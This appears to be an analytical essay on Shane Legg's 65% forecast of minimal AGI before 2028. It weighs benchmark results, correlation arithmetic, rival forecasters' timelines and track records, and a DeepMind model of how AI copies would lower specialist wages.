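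Even Astra's score of 62.7% is probably higher than a typical person's. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The comparison is rough because Astra was scored on a different, semi-private set, though that set seems to have been harder for GPT-5.6 Sol than the public one. With its reasoning kept, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but it acknowledged that Astra had matched and surpassed them on this measure.

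Astra could work out an unfamiliar game within one session. This kind of fast learning is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, and AI could hardly do it six months earlier. ARC Prize still doesn't call this AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals while the real world is open-ended. The models also receive each frame as text, so the result doesn't show whether they can handle perspective or other visual problems. The test doesn't require remembering a game for weeks or gradually getting better at it, so it leaves out the slow learning that Legg described.

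### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing. It concluded that no empirical test is generally accepted. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't account for. It also noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

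Astra's scores on newer benchmarks varied widely.

| Benchmark | Astra's score |
| --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

Nearly everyone would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains research-level mathematics, and most people would do badly on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge in many subjects. These percentages therefore don't measure how far Astra is from the typical person. Astra could be a minimal AGI without answering any more of the questions on either test.

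Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the machine must be a robot, which a minimal AGI does not have to be. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Legg would not allow any failures, though his tasks are ones people can typically do.

The AGI Society also noted that OpenAI used two systems in its work on the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. An internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed solution, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Legg's definition concerns a single agent, so it can't be met by combining results from one system that is best at learning games, another at freelance work and a third at mathematics.

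AI was very strong at mathematics by the time of Legg's forecast. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude five days before Legg's posts. The problem had been open since 1859. But AI's abilities are so uneven that a system that can help with such a proof may still be unable to count the lines in a diagram.

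### Freelance projects and long tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A table in the same announcement lists about 21% for Astra, which had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3.

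This work is much harder than minimal AGI requires, because it compares AI with a professional in each field. No single freelancer could do all the projects, and the typical person, who can't produce an architect's drawings or a studio's animation, would probably succeed on very few. A score of 41.3% is therefore far above the typical person's, and a failure counts against minimal AGI only if a typical person would have succeeded.

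It also covers less than minimal AGI requires. Freelance projects have a brief and something to deliver at the end, so an agent could complete every one and still be unable to learn a card game a friend has just made up or settle into a job over a year. Clients also tend to hire strangers for work that is easy to specify and hand over, so the projects leave out much of what people do all day.

The failed projects could still be a good place to look for weaknesses at things a typical person can do. If an agent draws a house whose windows are in different places in the front and side views, it might lack professional skill, or it might have the same trouble with perspective that Legg described. The overall score doesn't distinguish between the two, so someone would have to check each failure for whether a typical person would have noticed the mistake.

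METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures their practical ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would take. It fits a curve to a model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths, and the model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses Time Horizon 1.1, a version of the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this version increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

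METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger suite as nearly saturated. METR's data were still based on it in October, when Metavert read them. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks, its exact time horizon depends on a handful of the longest ones and on the shape of the fitted curve. I am therefore more confident that the strongest models of late 2026 can often do software tasks lasting a working day than I am in any precise number of hours.

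METR also reports an 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. Metavert describes it as always much shorter than the 50% horizon. This is some evidence about models' reliability, but people presumably also need much shorter tasks to succeed that often, and the tasks are mostly software engineering, which the typical person can't do at all.

### Why an average cannot settle it

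Legg's definition covers every cognitive task that people can typically do, so an AI's weakest ability determines whether it qualifies. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues take the plain average of ten component scores, but they warn that an AI could reach 90% with zero for memory storage and would then have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. GPT-5's average is 57%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) would be zero because one of the scores is zero.

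The same problem affects forecasts. Suppose there are 200 kinds of ordinary task, and for each one we are 99% sure that AI will match the typical person by the end of 2027. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it matches people on all of them is

0.99^200 ≈ 13%

To be 65% sure that AI will have reached parity on all 200, we would need to be about 99.8% sure of each. Parity doesn't require AI to succeed on every attempt, since people make mistakes too.

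The tasks are not really independent. Progress in visual reasoning would help with maps, diagrams and furniture instructions at the same time, and a generally better model would do better at nearly everything. To see how much this matters, suppose that success on each task depends on a shared factor and on something particular to that task, both normally distributed. With a correlation of ρ between any two tasks, the chance of parity on all 200 is

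P = ∫ φ(z) · Φ((2.326 + √ρ · z) / √(1 − ρ))^200 dz

Here z is the shared factor, φ is the normal density, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and 2.326 is the value that gives each task a 99% chance.

| Correlation between tasks | Chance of parity on all 200 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 13% |
| 0.2 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 (all succeed or fail together) | 99% |

A moderate correlation is therefore enough to make 65% possible. I don't know how strong the correlation is, and nobody can get it from a benchmark. The AI's chance of matching people also won't be 99% on every task. If it is certain to match them on 198 tasks and certain to fall short on two, its average chance is still 99%, but it has no chance of matching them on all 200.

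The chance that AI can do all the required tasks can't be higher than its chance of doing the one it is least likely to manage, even if success on different tasks is correlated. If Legg is 65% sure of minimal AGI before 2028, then to be consistent he must be at least 65% sure that AI will learn on the job as well as a typical person by then, however well it does at mathematics.

### Extending the trends to the end of 2027

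The trends favor Legg's forecast if they continue. The score in *A Definition of AGI* rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out about two years and five months apart. At that rate, it would reach 87% around the end of 2027 and 95% in the second half of 2028. Adam Khoja, who helped write the paper, gave a similar forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), with a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident.

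Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen faster. The odds of success on a project rose from 1:39 to about 7:10 in roughly a year, a 27-fold increase. Another 27-fold increase by the end of 2027 would bring the success rate to 95%. If progress were half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the rate would be about 79%. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but even at the slower pace, an AI would do most of these projects as well as professionals.

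Time horizons have also grown faster than they used to. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the newer rate at about 10-fold a year. Over the 13 months between Legg's posts and his deadline, the older rate would multiply a time horizon by 3.7 and the newer one by about 12. To reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of work in a job, by the end of 2027, a model would have needed a horizon of about 160 hours in November 2026 at the newer rate, or about 540 hours at the older one. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget and could no longer expand so quickly.

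However, none of these trends measures the ability that seems furthest behind. *A Definition of AGI* gave both models zero for memory storage, and the essay *Continual Learning* argues that this makes forecasting impossible because there is no trend to extrapolate. The projection of 87% has the same flaw because it assumes that the total score will keep rising at the same rate. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading, writing and mathematics, so more of the remaining points have to come from components whose scores had not risen at all.

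In March 2026 the best AI scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3, and there was no trend to extrapolate there either, yet Astra solved nearly all of it within six months. A score near zero can mean that an ability is far away, or that a system lacks one component it needs to show its other abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol was held back in large part by not keeping its reasoning. I agree with the essay that the zero makes the date hard to predict, but ARC-AGI-3 shows that the date could still be soon.

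Khoja and Hiscott expect business-as-usual research and engineering to close most of the remaining gaps. That seems right for visual reasoning, which Legg expected to improve with the right data. I am less sure about continual learning, because Astra's notes are only part of what Legg thought it needed.

Benchmark trends in general also tend to overstate progress on ordinary tasks that nobody has thought to test, because developers can see a popular benchmark and work on what it measures. Legg's search team would look for failures on those untested tasks. Some of these failures will disappear as models improve in general, without anyone working on them. But if even a few need separate attention, researchers have 13 months to find and fix them.

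## What other forecasters expect, and how they have done

Between September and early December 2026, other well-known forecasters gave dates for AGI, or for something beyond it, that ranged from "now" to 2040. Most of them were forecasting something harder to achieve than Legg's minimal AGI, so a later date does not necessarily contradict his 65% forecast.

### From "AGI has arrived" to 2040

Brockman and Huang gave the earliest date, since both thought in September that AGI was already here. According to the AGI Society, Brockman called the release of GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era". He thought people might look back on this period as when AGI was created, possibly with Astra. Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to the ten-task test that he and Brundage had proposed. Without Brockman and Huang's definition of AGI, we can't tell whether they disagree with Legg. If they meant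 what he means by minimal AGI, they thought it had arrived more than two months before he gave it a 65% chance.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Legg and runs it, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October that AGI was two to three years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years. Less than a year passed between the two forecasts, so he moved his expected dates earlier, although Kanchwala warns that other outlets give different figures for the earlier forecast. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) also puts his forecast at 2028 or 2029 and adds that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

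Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein test" for such a system, in which researchers would train it only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1912 is a small fraction of what current models learn from. A success would be strong evidence of originality, but it wouldn't show that the system could adapt to an ordinary job.

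The two founders' dates are therefore less alike than they look. In December 2025, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean 2030 to 2033 if minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027. Hassabis expects something close to full AGI by about October 2029. Either Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg about full AGI, or Legg has since shortened the gap he expects between minimal and full AGI too.

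The AI Futures Project is a research group known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecast of 10 November 2026 has the most explicit method. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. It then estimated when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

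A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste" gave July or September 2027. An exponential fit to staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulated futures from its full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. All the group's forecasters now think this superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

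Two days after Legg's posts, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the most bullish member of the group, discussed timelines with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation start-up Mechanize. Each estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

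Several other forecasts from the autumn fall between these positions. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen to Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026). He gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, assuming nobody slows down.

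In September, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, gave a slightly later forecast on an episode that Patel published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Schulman thought that in three to four years AI might surpass top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he also recalled having argued for a year and a half that models' weak learning abilities limit their usefulness at work.

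The forecasting site Metaculus combines the views of about 1,900 people. In early December 2026, its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed a date of 15 April 2030. In late October 2025 the date had been June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. The expected wait fell from 7.6 years to 3.4 in just over 13 months. The question sets a higher bar than Legg's forecast in one important way, since the system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a model car. The developer must also announce the system publicly, whereas an unreleased system could fulfil Legg's forecast.

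In large surveys, AI researchers have tended to give much later dates than Legg. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over 1,000 of them, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel includes experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Its forecasts in Todd's article cover specific measures of AI progress, not a date for AGI.

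| Forecaster | Event | Date and probability | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brockman and Huang, September 2026 | AGI, undefined | Already here | Judgement |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Judgement, unnamed metrics |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends, a model and judgement |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement |
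| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Judgement, with a scenario |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Judgement |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion, AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Judgement, informed by the group's model |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Judgement |
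| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgement |
| Schulman, September 2026 | AI better than top experts at all computer work | 2029 or 2030 | Judgement |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | General AI system, with robotics | April 2030 | Combined forecasts |
| LEAP panel | METR 80% time horizon of 3 hours | End of 2026 (reached in April) | Individual forecasts |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median about 2054 (happened in 2026) | Survey |

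### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Erdil's answers show most clearly how much a forecast's date depends on the event chosen. He expects AIs in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is 2040, 13 years later. The whole gap comes from the choice of event, because he gave both dates on the same occasion. Quoting only the 2040 date may make him sound far more sceptical of Legg's forecast than he is.

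The wording of a survey question can matter even more. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), a personal research page, notes that the median moves by more than seventy years when a survey asks about automating all occupations instead of all cognitive tasks. Some of this difference could be real, because many occupations involve physical work. But seventy years is a long time for robotics to lag behind, so respondents are probably also reacting to the wording.

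Kokotajlo and Erdil were forecasting the same event by the same date. Kokotajlo gave it better than even odds and Erdil gave it odds of 1 to 4, so their odds differed by a factor of more than four. Both told Patel that this was not a huge difference, and they may be right if the question is whether to prepare. But they still disagree about AI, not about definitions. Definitions also don't explain why a forecast quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten differs from the AI Futures Project's. It gives a 25% chance by 2027 of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a lower probability for a slightly easier event.

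If AI that can automate all white-collar work would also be a minimal AGI, then minimal AGI must be at least as likely as that AI. The AI Futures Project's forecasters must therefore give minimal AGI before 2028 at least 35–65%, and presumably more, because it is easier to achieve. By that reasoning, Legg's 65% is not extreme.

However, AI's abilities are so uneven that it could reach a seemingly harder milestone before an easier one. An AI could take over AI research but still be unable to learn a job the way a new employee does, and it would then fail Legg's test. In that case, superhuman AI researchers would exist before minimal AGI, although they might close the remaining gaps quickly. Forecasts of superhuman AI researchers therefore support Legg's forecast less strongly than forecasts of AI that can do all office work.

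### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

On 24 October 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, AI company leaders and himself with what AI had done over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. The researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the company leaders had been mostly too optimistic, and Todd thought their error was small. His own forecasts came from an article he published in March 2025 and from the LEAP panel, which he joined that August.

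| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
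| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The mathematics forecasts were the least accurate. OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had given a 7% chance of a result like this by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

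Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misjudged low scores. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark on which AI still does badly can be closer to being solved than it looks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 followed a similar pattern in 2026.

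Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. He calls their forecasts only slightly too optimistic, but 18 months is three times as long as six. For longer forecasts, it matters a great deal whether events tend to come a year later than leaders predict or take three times as long.

We can apply both versions to Legg's forecast. If we assume a constant hazard rate, his 65% implies a rate of about 0.96 a year and even odds by August 2027. If company leaders' predictions come true up to a year late, the corrected even-odds date falls between August 2027 and August 2028. If the wait can be up to three times as long as predicted, the range extends to January 2029. The end of 2027 is nearer the early end of both ranges, which is a reason to put the chance of minimal AGI by then somewhat below 65%.

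### Why other scorekeepers reach a different verdict

The same leaders fare much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It had settled five of its 11 forecasts by early September, and only one of the five had come true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists.

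The ledger covers what it calls the loudest public predictions, and a bold prediction with a short deadline is more likely to attract attention and more likely to fail. It also scores each prediction as a hit or a miss. If a leader predicted something for the end of 2025 and it happened in June 2026, that would count as a miss, while under Todd's rule the leader would have been only slightly early. The sample is also tiny. One success in five settled cases is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

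Hinton's record also depends on what one measures. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, which is a claim about ability. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024. He may well have been wrong about ability, but the growth in jobs doesn't prove it. Someone could misjudge Legg's forecast in the same way if minimal AGI arrived in 2027 and employment barely changed.

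Todd's selection is skewed the opposite way. Most of his measures are benchmarks or revenue, where progress was fast and easy to count. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. A scorer who asked mainly about the wider economy would have found forecasters much better calibrated and given leaders like Altman worse scores.

Even on benchmarks, accuracy depends on who is forecasting. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd had expected far slower progress on FrontierMath than occurred. The median for OSWorld was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

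Results from a 2022 tournament on existential risks, which covered much more than AI, give little reason to prefer one kind of forecaster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Predicting no change worked because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. It would have done terribly on Todd's benchmarks, where extending the faster trend would have done well.

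A forecast's score can depend heavily on the choice of measures, as with AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first put progress at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. Todd gives 70–90%. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the boost AI gave to programmers was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion in September, while AI 2027 had $38 billion for the largest company.

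The group's forecasts have also moved back and forth. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, even his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report in November. To its credit, the group publishes these changes, but its forecasts shifted a long way because of that one report, and the next could reverse the shift.

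### Legg's stake in the answer

The obvious objection to Legg's forecast is that he helps run a company that gains if people believe AGI is near, because that belief attracts investors, customers and staff. The company had also already committed itself to this view in public. When Google DeepMind launched its institute in September, Constantin summed up the company's position as "AGI is close". Todd's finding that company leaders lean towards optimism is also some reason to discount the 65%.

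The reply is that the same job lets Legg see unreleased models and unpublished failed experiments. He may already know whether the next model will stay on a trend, while an outsider extending that trend has to guess.

People without Legg's financial stake reach similar numbers. Kokotajlo has no AI model to sell and is more bullish than Legg. Christiano is on OpenAI's board, but he used his forecast to argue that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their research. Erdil's company would benefit from automation, yet he gives the later dates. A person's financial interest is therefore a poor guide to their forecast. Legg said in September that it was premature to announce AGI, but the claims were about a rival's model, so his caution did not hurt Google.

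The accuracy of company leaders since early 2025 doesn't show whether they had knowledge or were merely optimistic, because people who always predict fast progress will look well informed whenever progress is fast. A fairer comparison would include questions on which progress turned out to be slow. Insiders would have shown knowledge if they had correctly predicted which abilities would arrive late as well as which would arrive early. In the ledger's small sample, Altman and Musk did not predict both correctly.

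Legg could also make his forecast easier to check. He could write down which results changed his mind and which abilities he expects by, say, June 2027, and leave the document with an outside body to publish later. Outsiders could then see whether he had predicted the details or only the general direction. Giving outsiders access to Google DeepMind would be quicker. METR used its access to Anthropic to make its estimate for the company, and people who had discounted Anthropic's statements about itself changed their minds as a result. A similar report on Google DeepMind would be more useful than more interviews.

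### Whether the post signals progress inside Google

One reaction to Legg's posts was that he must have seen unannounced progress inside Google. He had given roughly even odds for so long that a rise to 65% looked like a response to something new. A month earlier, Hassabis, who presumably sees the same internal results, had brought his own dates forward. The day after the posts, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that Google had joined the run of AI proofs, so it was clearly making progress in at least one field.

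Public news could explain the change just as well. METR's report had already led the AI Futures Project and many others to shorten their timelines that month. The Riemann proof was only days old. VentureBeat listed several other AI-assisted results from the same ten days, including a proposed framework for quantizing gravity and conjectures that a 16-year-old solved by running her own AI pipeline on a laptop. Mowshowitz thought many of November's new forecasts came from people catching up with evidence they should have considered months earlier. Legg may have been doing the same.

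The posts are evidence of an unannounced advance at Google to the extent that Legg was more likely to write them if there had been one. Suppose we thought there was a 30% chance of such an advance, and that it would have made Legg twice as likely to write the posts. Reading them would then raise our estimate to 46%. If he would have been just as likely to write them from the public news alone, our estimate would stay at 30%.

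More mathematical proofs would be weak evidence about minimal AGI, because AI was already far better at mathematics than a typical person. Progress on continual learning would be much more relevant. On Patel's September episode, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the platform Baseten, said that when developers keep updating a model in small steps with either of two common training methods, it starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of updates. He said reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. If Google DeepMind had found a way around this, Legg would have had a good reason to raise his estimate. But if it already had a system that learned on the job as well as a person does, an estimate of 65% would be strangely low.

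## A model of what minimal AGI does to firms, wages and jobs

Legg's forecast gives a date for minimal AGI but doesn't cover how it would affect people's work. He had addressed that question less than a month earlier in *Organizing Intelligence*, a working paper dated 31 October 2026 (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). He wrote it with two Google DeepMind colleagues, Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics, and Andrew Koh, a research scientist. *Organizing Intelligence* presents a mathematical model of an economy in which people and AI agents form competing firms. The three used the model to work out how wages, employment and firm size would change as AI improved.

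Imas, Koh and Legg wrote *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) to explain why AI could beat people on so many tests yet change the economy so little. A benchmark usually compares one AI with one person, whereas whole organizations compete in a market. They made the same argument for a wider audience in a companion essay for the DeepMind Institute.

The model gives every worker, human or AI, two abilities. Competence is skill at productive tasks, and it sets how much each worker produces in a firm of a given size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it sets how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

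In the paper's main example, a minimal AGI matches or exceeds the average person working alone in both competence and coordination. It does not beat the best human at every task, and its coordination stays below the level at which a larger firm always produces more per worker.

Under Legg's everyday definition, an AI that fails a single ordinary task is not a minimal AGI. The economic definition uses averages, so an AI that was excellent at programming and poor at writing could qualify. But an AI that met Legg's definition when working alone would fail the economic one if it worked badly in a team of its own copies. So the model's results may not follow even if his forecast comes true in the everyday sense.

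### Fourteen people without AI

The example has 14 people in three roles.

| Role | Number | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination | Competence alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |

To find a firm's competence L, we average its workers' coding skills (a) and their writing skills (b), then take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

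L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. Three coders and three writers together average 5 at coding and 5 at writing, so their team has a competence of 5, although no member has improved at either skill. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

The gain comes entirely from the harmonic mean. With an ordinary mean, a lone coder would score 5 and a mixed team would do no better. Imas and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because a shortfall in any essential skill can hold back the whole product. That is reasonable for software that needs both working code and clear instructions, but less so for work that people can do well with one skill.

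新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay and the paper, says the researchers also looked for this pattern in real people. They tested 100 people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. This is weak support. Human abilities usually correlate, so the 100 people may have been unusual. The report also doesn't specify whether the pairs worked together or the researchers combined their separate scores.

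Output per worker depends on competence L, the number of workers m and their average coordination k:

output per worker = L · e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(k − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly as a small firm grows and then levels off. The last factor combines two effects of firm size. Workers build on what their colleagues produce, but they have to spread their attention over more people. When k is below 1, the second effect is stronger, and this factor shrinks as the firm grows.

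To find the best size, we take the logarithm and set its derivative with respect to m to zero. This gives 1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − k)/(1 + m), and therefore

best size = 1.75/(1 − k) − 1

With a coordination of 0.75, the best firm size is six. Six coders in one firm produce 5.0 units each, compared with 3.6 when working alone and 4.8 in a firm of twelve. The best size doesn't depend on L, so more competent workers make a firm more productive without making it larger.

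Imas and colleagues assume a "deep" market, where buyers take any amount at a price of 0.3, and a "niche" market, where the price falls to zero at 200 units. Firms break even, so workers receive all the revenue before AI arrives. A coder in a firm with only coders earns 1.49. Once writers join, mixed teams of six produce 13.8 units per person and each specialist earns 4.13.

A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70. In a team of three coders, three writers and one coordinator, the coordinator earns 2.41 and each specialist earns 4.15. Adding the coordinator lowers the team's average skills but raises its coordination to 0.78 and its best size to seven. The two teams together produce 182 units, up from 165.

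### What the AI copies change

Imas and colleagues then add an AI with a skill of 1.69 at both tasks and a coordination of 0.78, the averages of the 14 people's scores when each works alone. Firms can rent any number of copies for 1 each.

An all-AI firm works best with about seven copies, which produce 4.95 units each, so a unit costs 0.202. The human teams are far more productive per worker, but there are only 14 people, and anyone can rent more AI. New AI firms keep entering until the price falls from 0.3 to 0.202.

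Specialist wages fall 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinator wages fall 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30. All 14 people keep working because even the lower wage is well above the 0.25 they could get outside these markets. The two coordinators and about five of the specialists work in a human firm, while the other seven or so specialists are spread among the AI firms.

Before AI arrived, a specialist's wage included a large premium for scarcity. Now a firm can always rent another copy, so it will pay a person only what their work saves in compute. For a specialist in an AI firm, this comes to

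1 + 1.97 − 0.07 = 2.90

The 1 is the cost of one AI copy, the 1.97 is the value of the specialist's better task skills, and the 0.07 is a deduction for slightly weaker coordination. A specialist is therefore worth 2.9 copies.

Adding a specialist to a firm now raises output by 14.4 units, up from 13.8, so the specialists' whole loss comes from the lower price. The coordinators lose from the lower price too, and their contribution also falls, from 8.0 units to 6.4.

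In a Substack post on 5 November, Imas drew two main lessons: that people should track more closely how well AI agents coordinate, and that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. If he is right about wages, AI could harm workers even while employment figures stay steady.

### Which average the AI matches

"Average" is ambiguous when everybody is specialized. Imas and colleagues take the average of people's overall competence, but Legg's "typical person" could also mean someone with the median or mean ability at each skill. Putting these alternatives into the paper's formulas gives very different wages.

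| What the AI matches | Coding and writing skills | Coordination | Specialist wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The median person on each ability | 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 4.15, no change |
| The average competence of people working alone | 1.69 and 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 |
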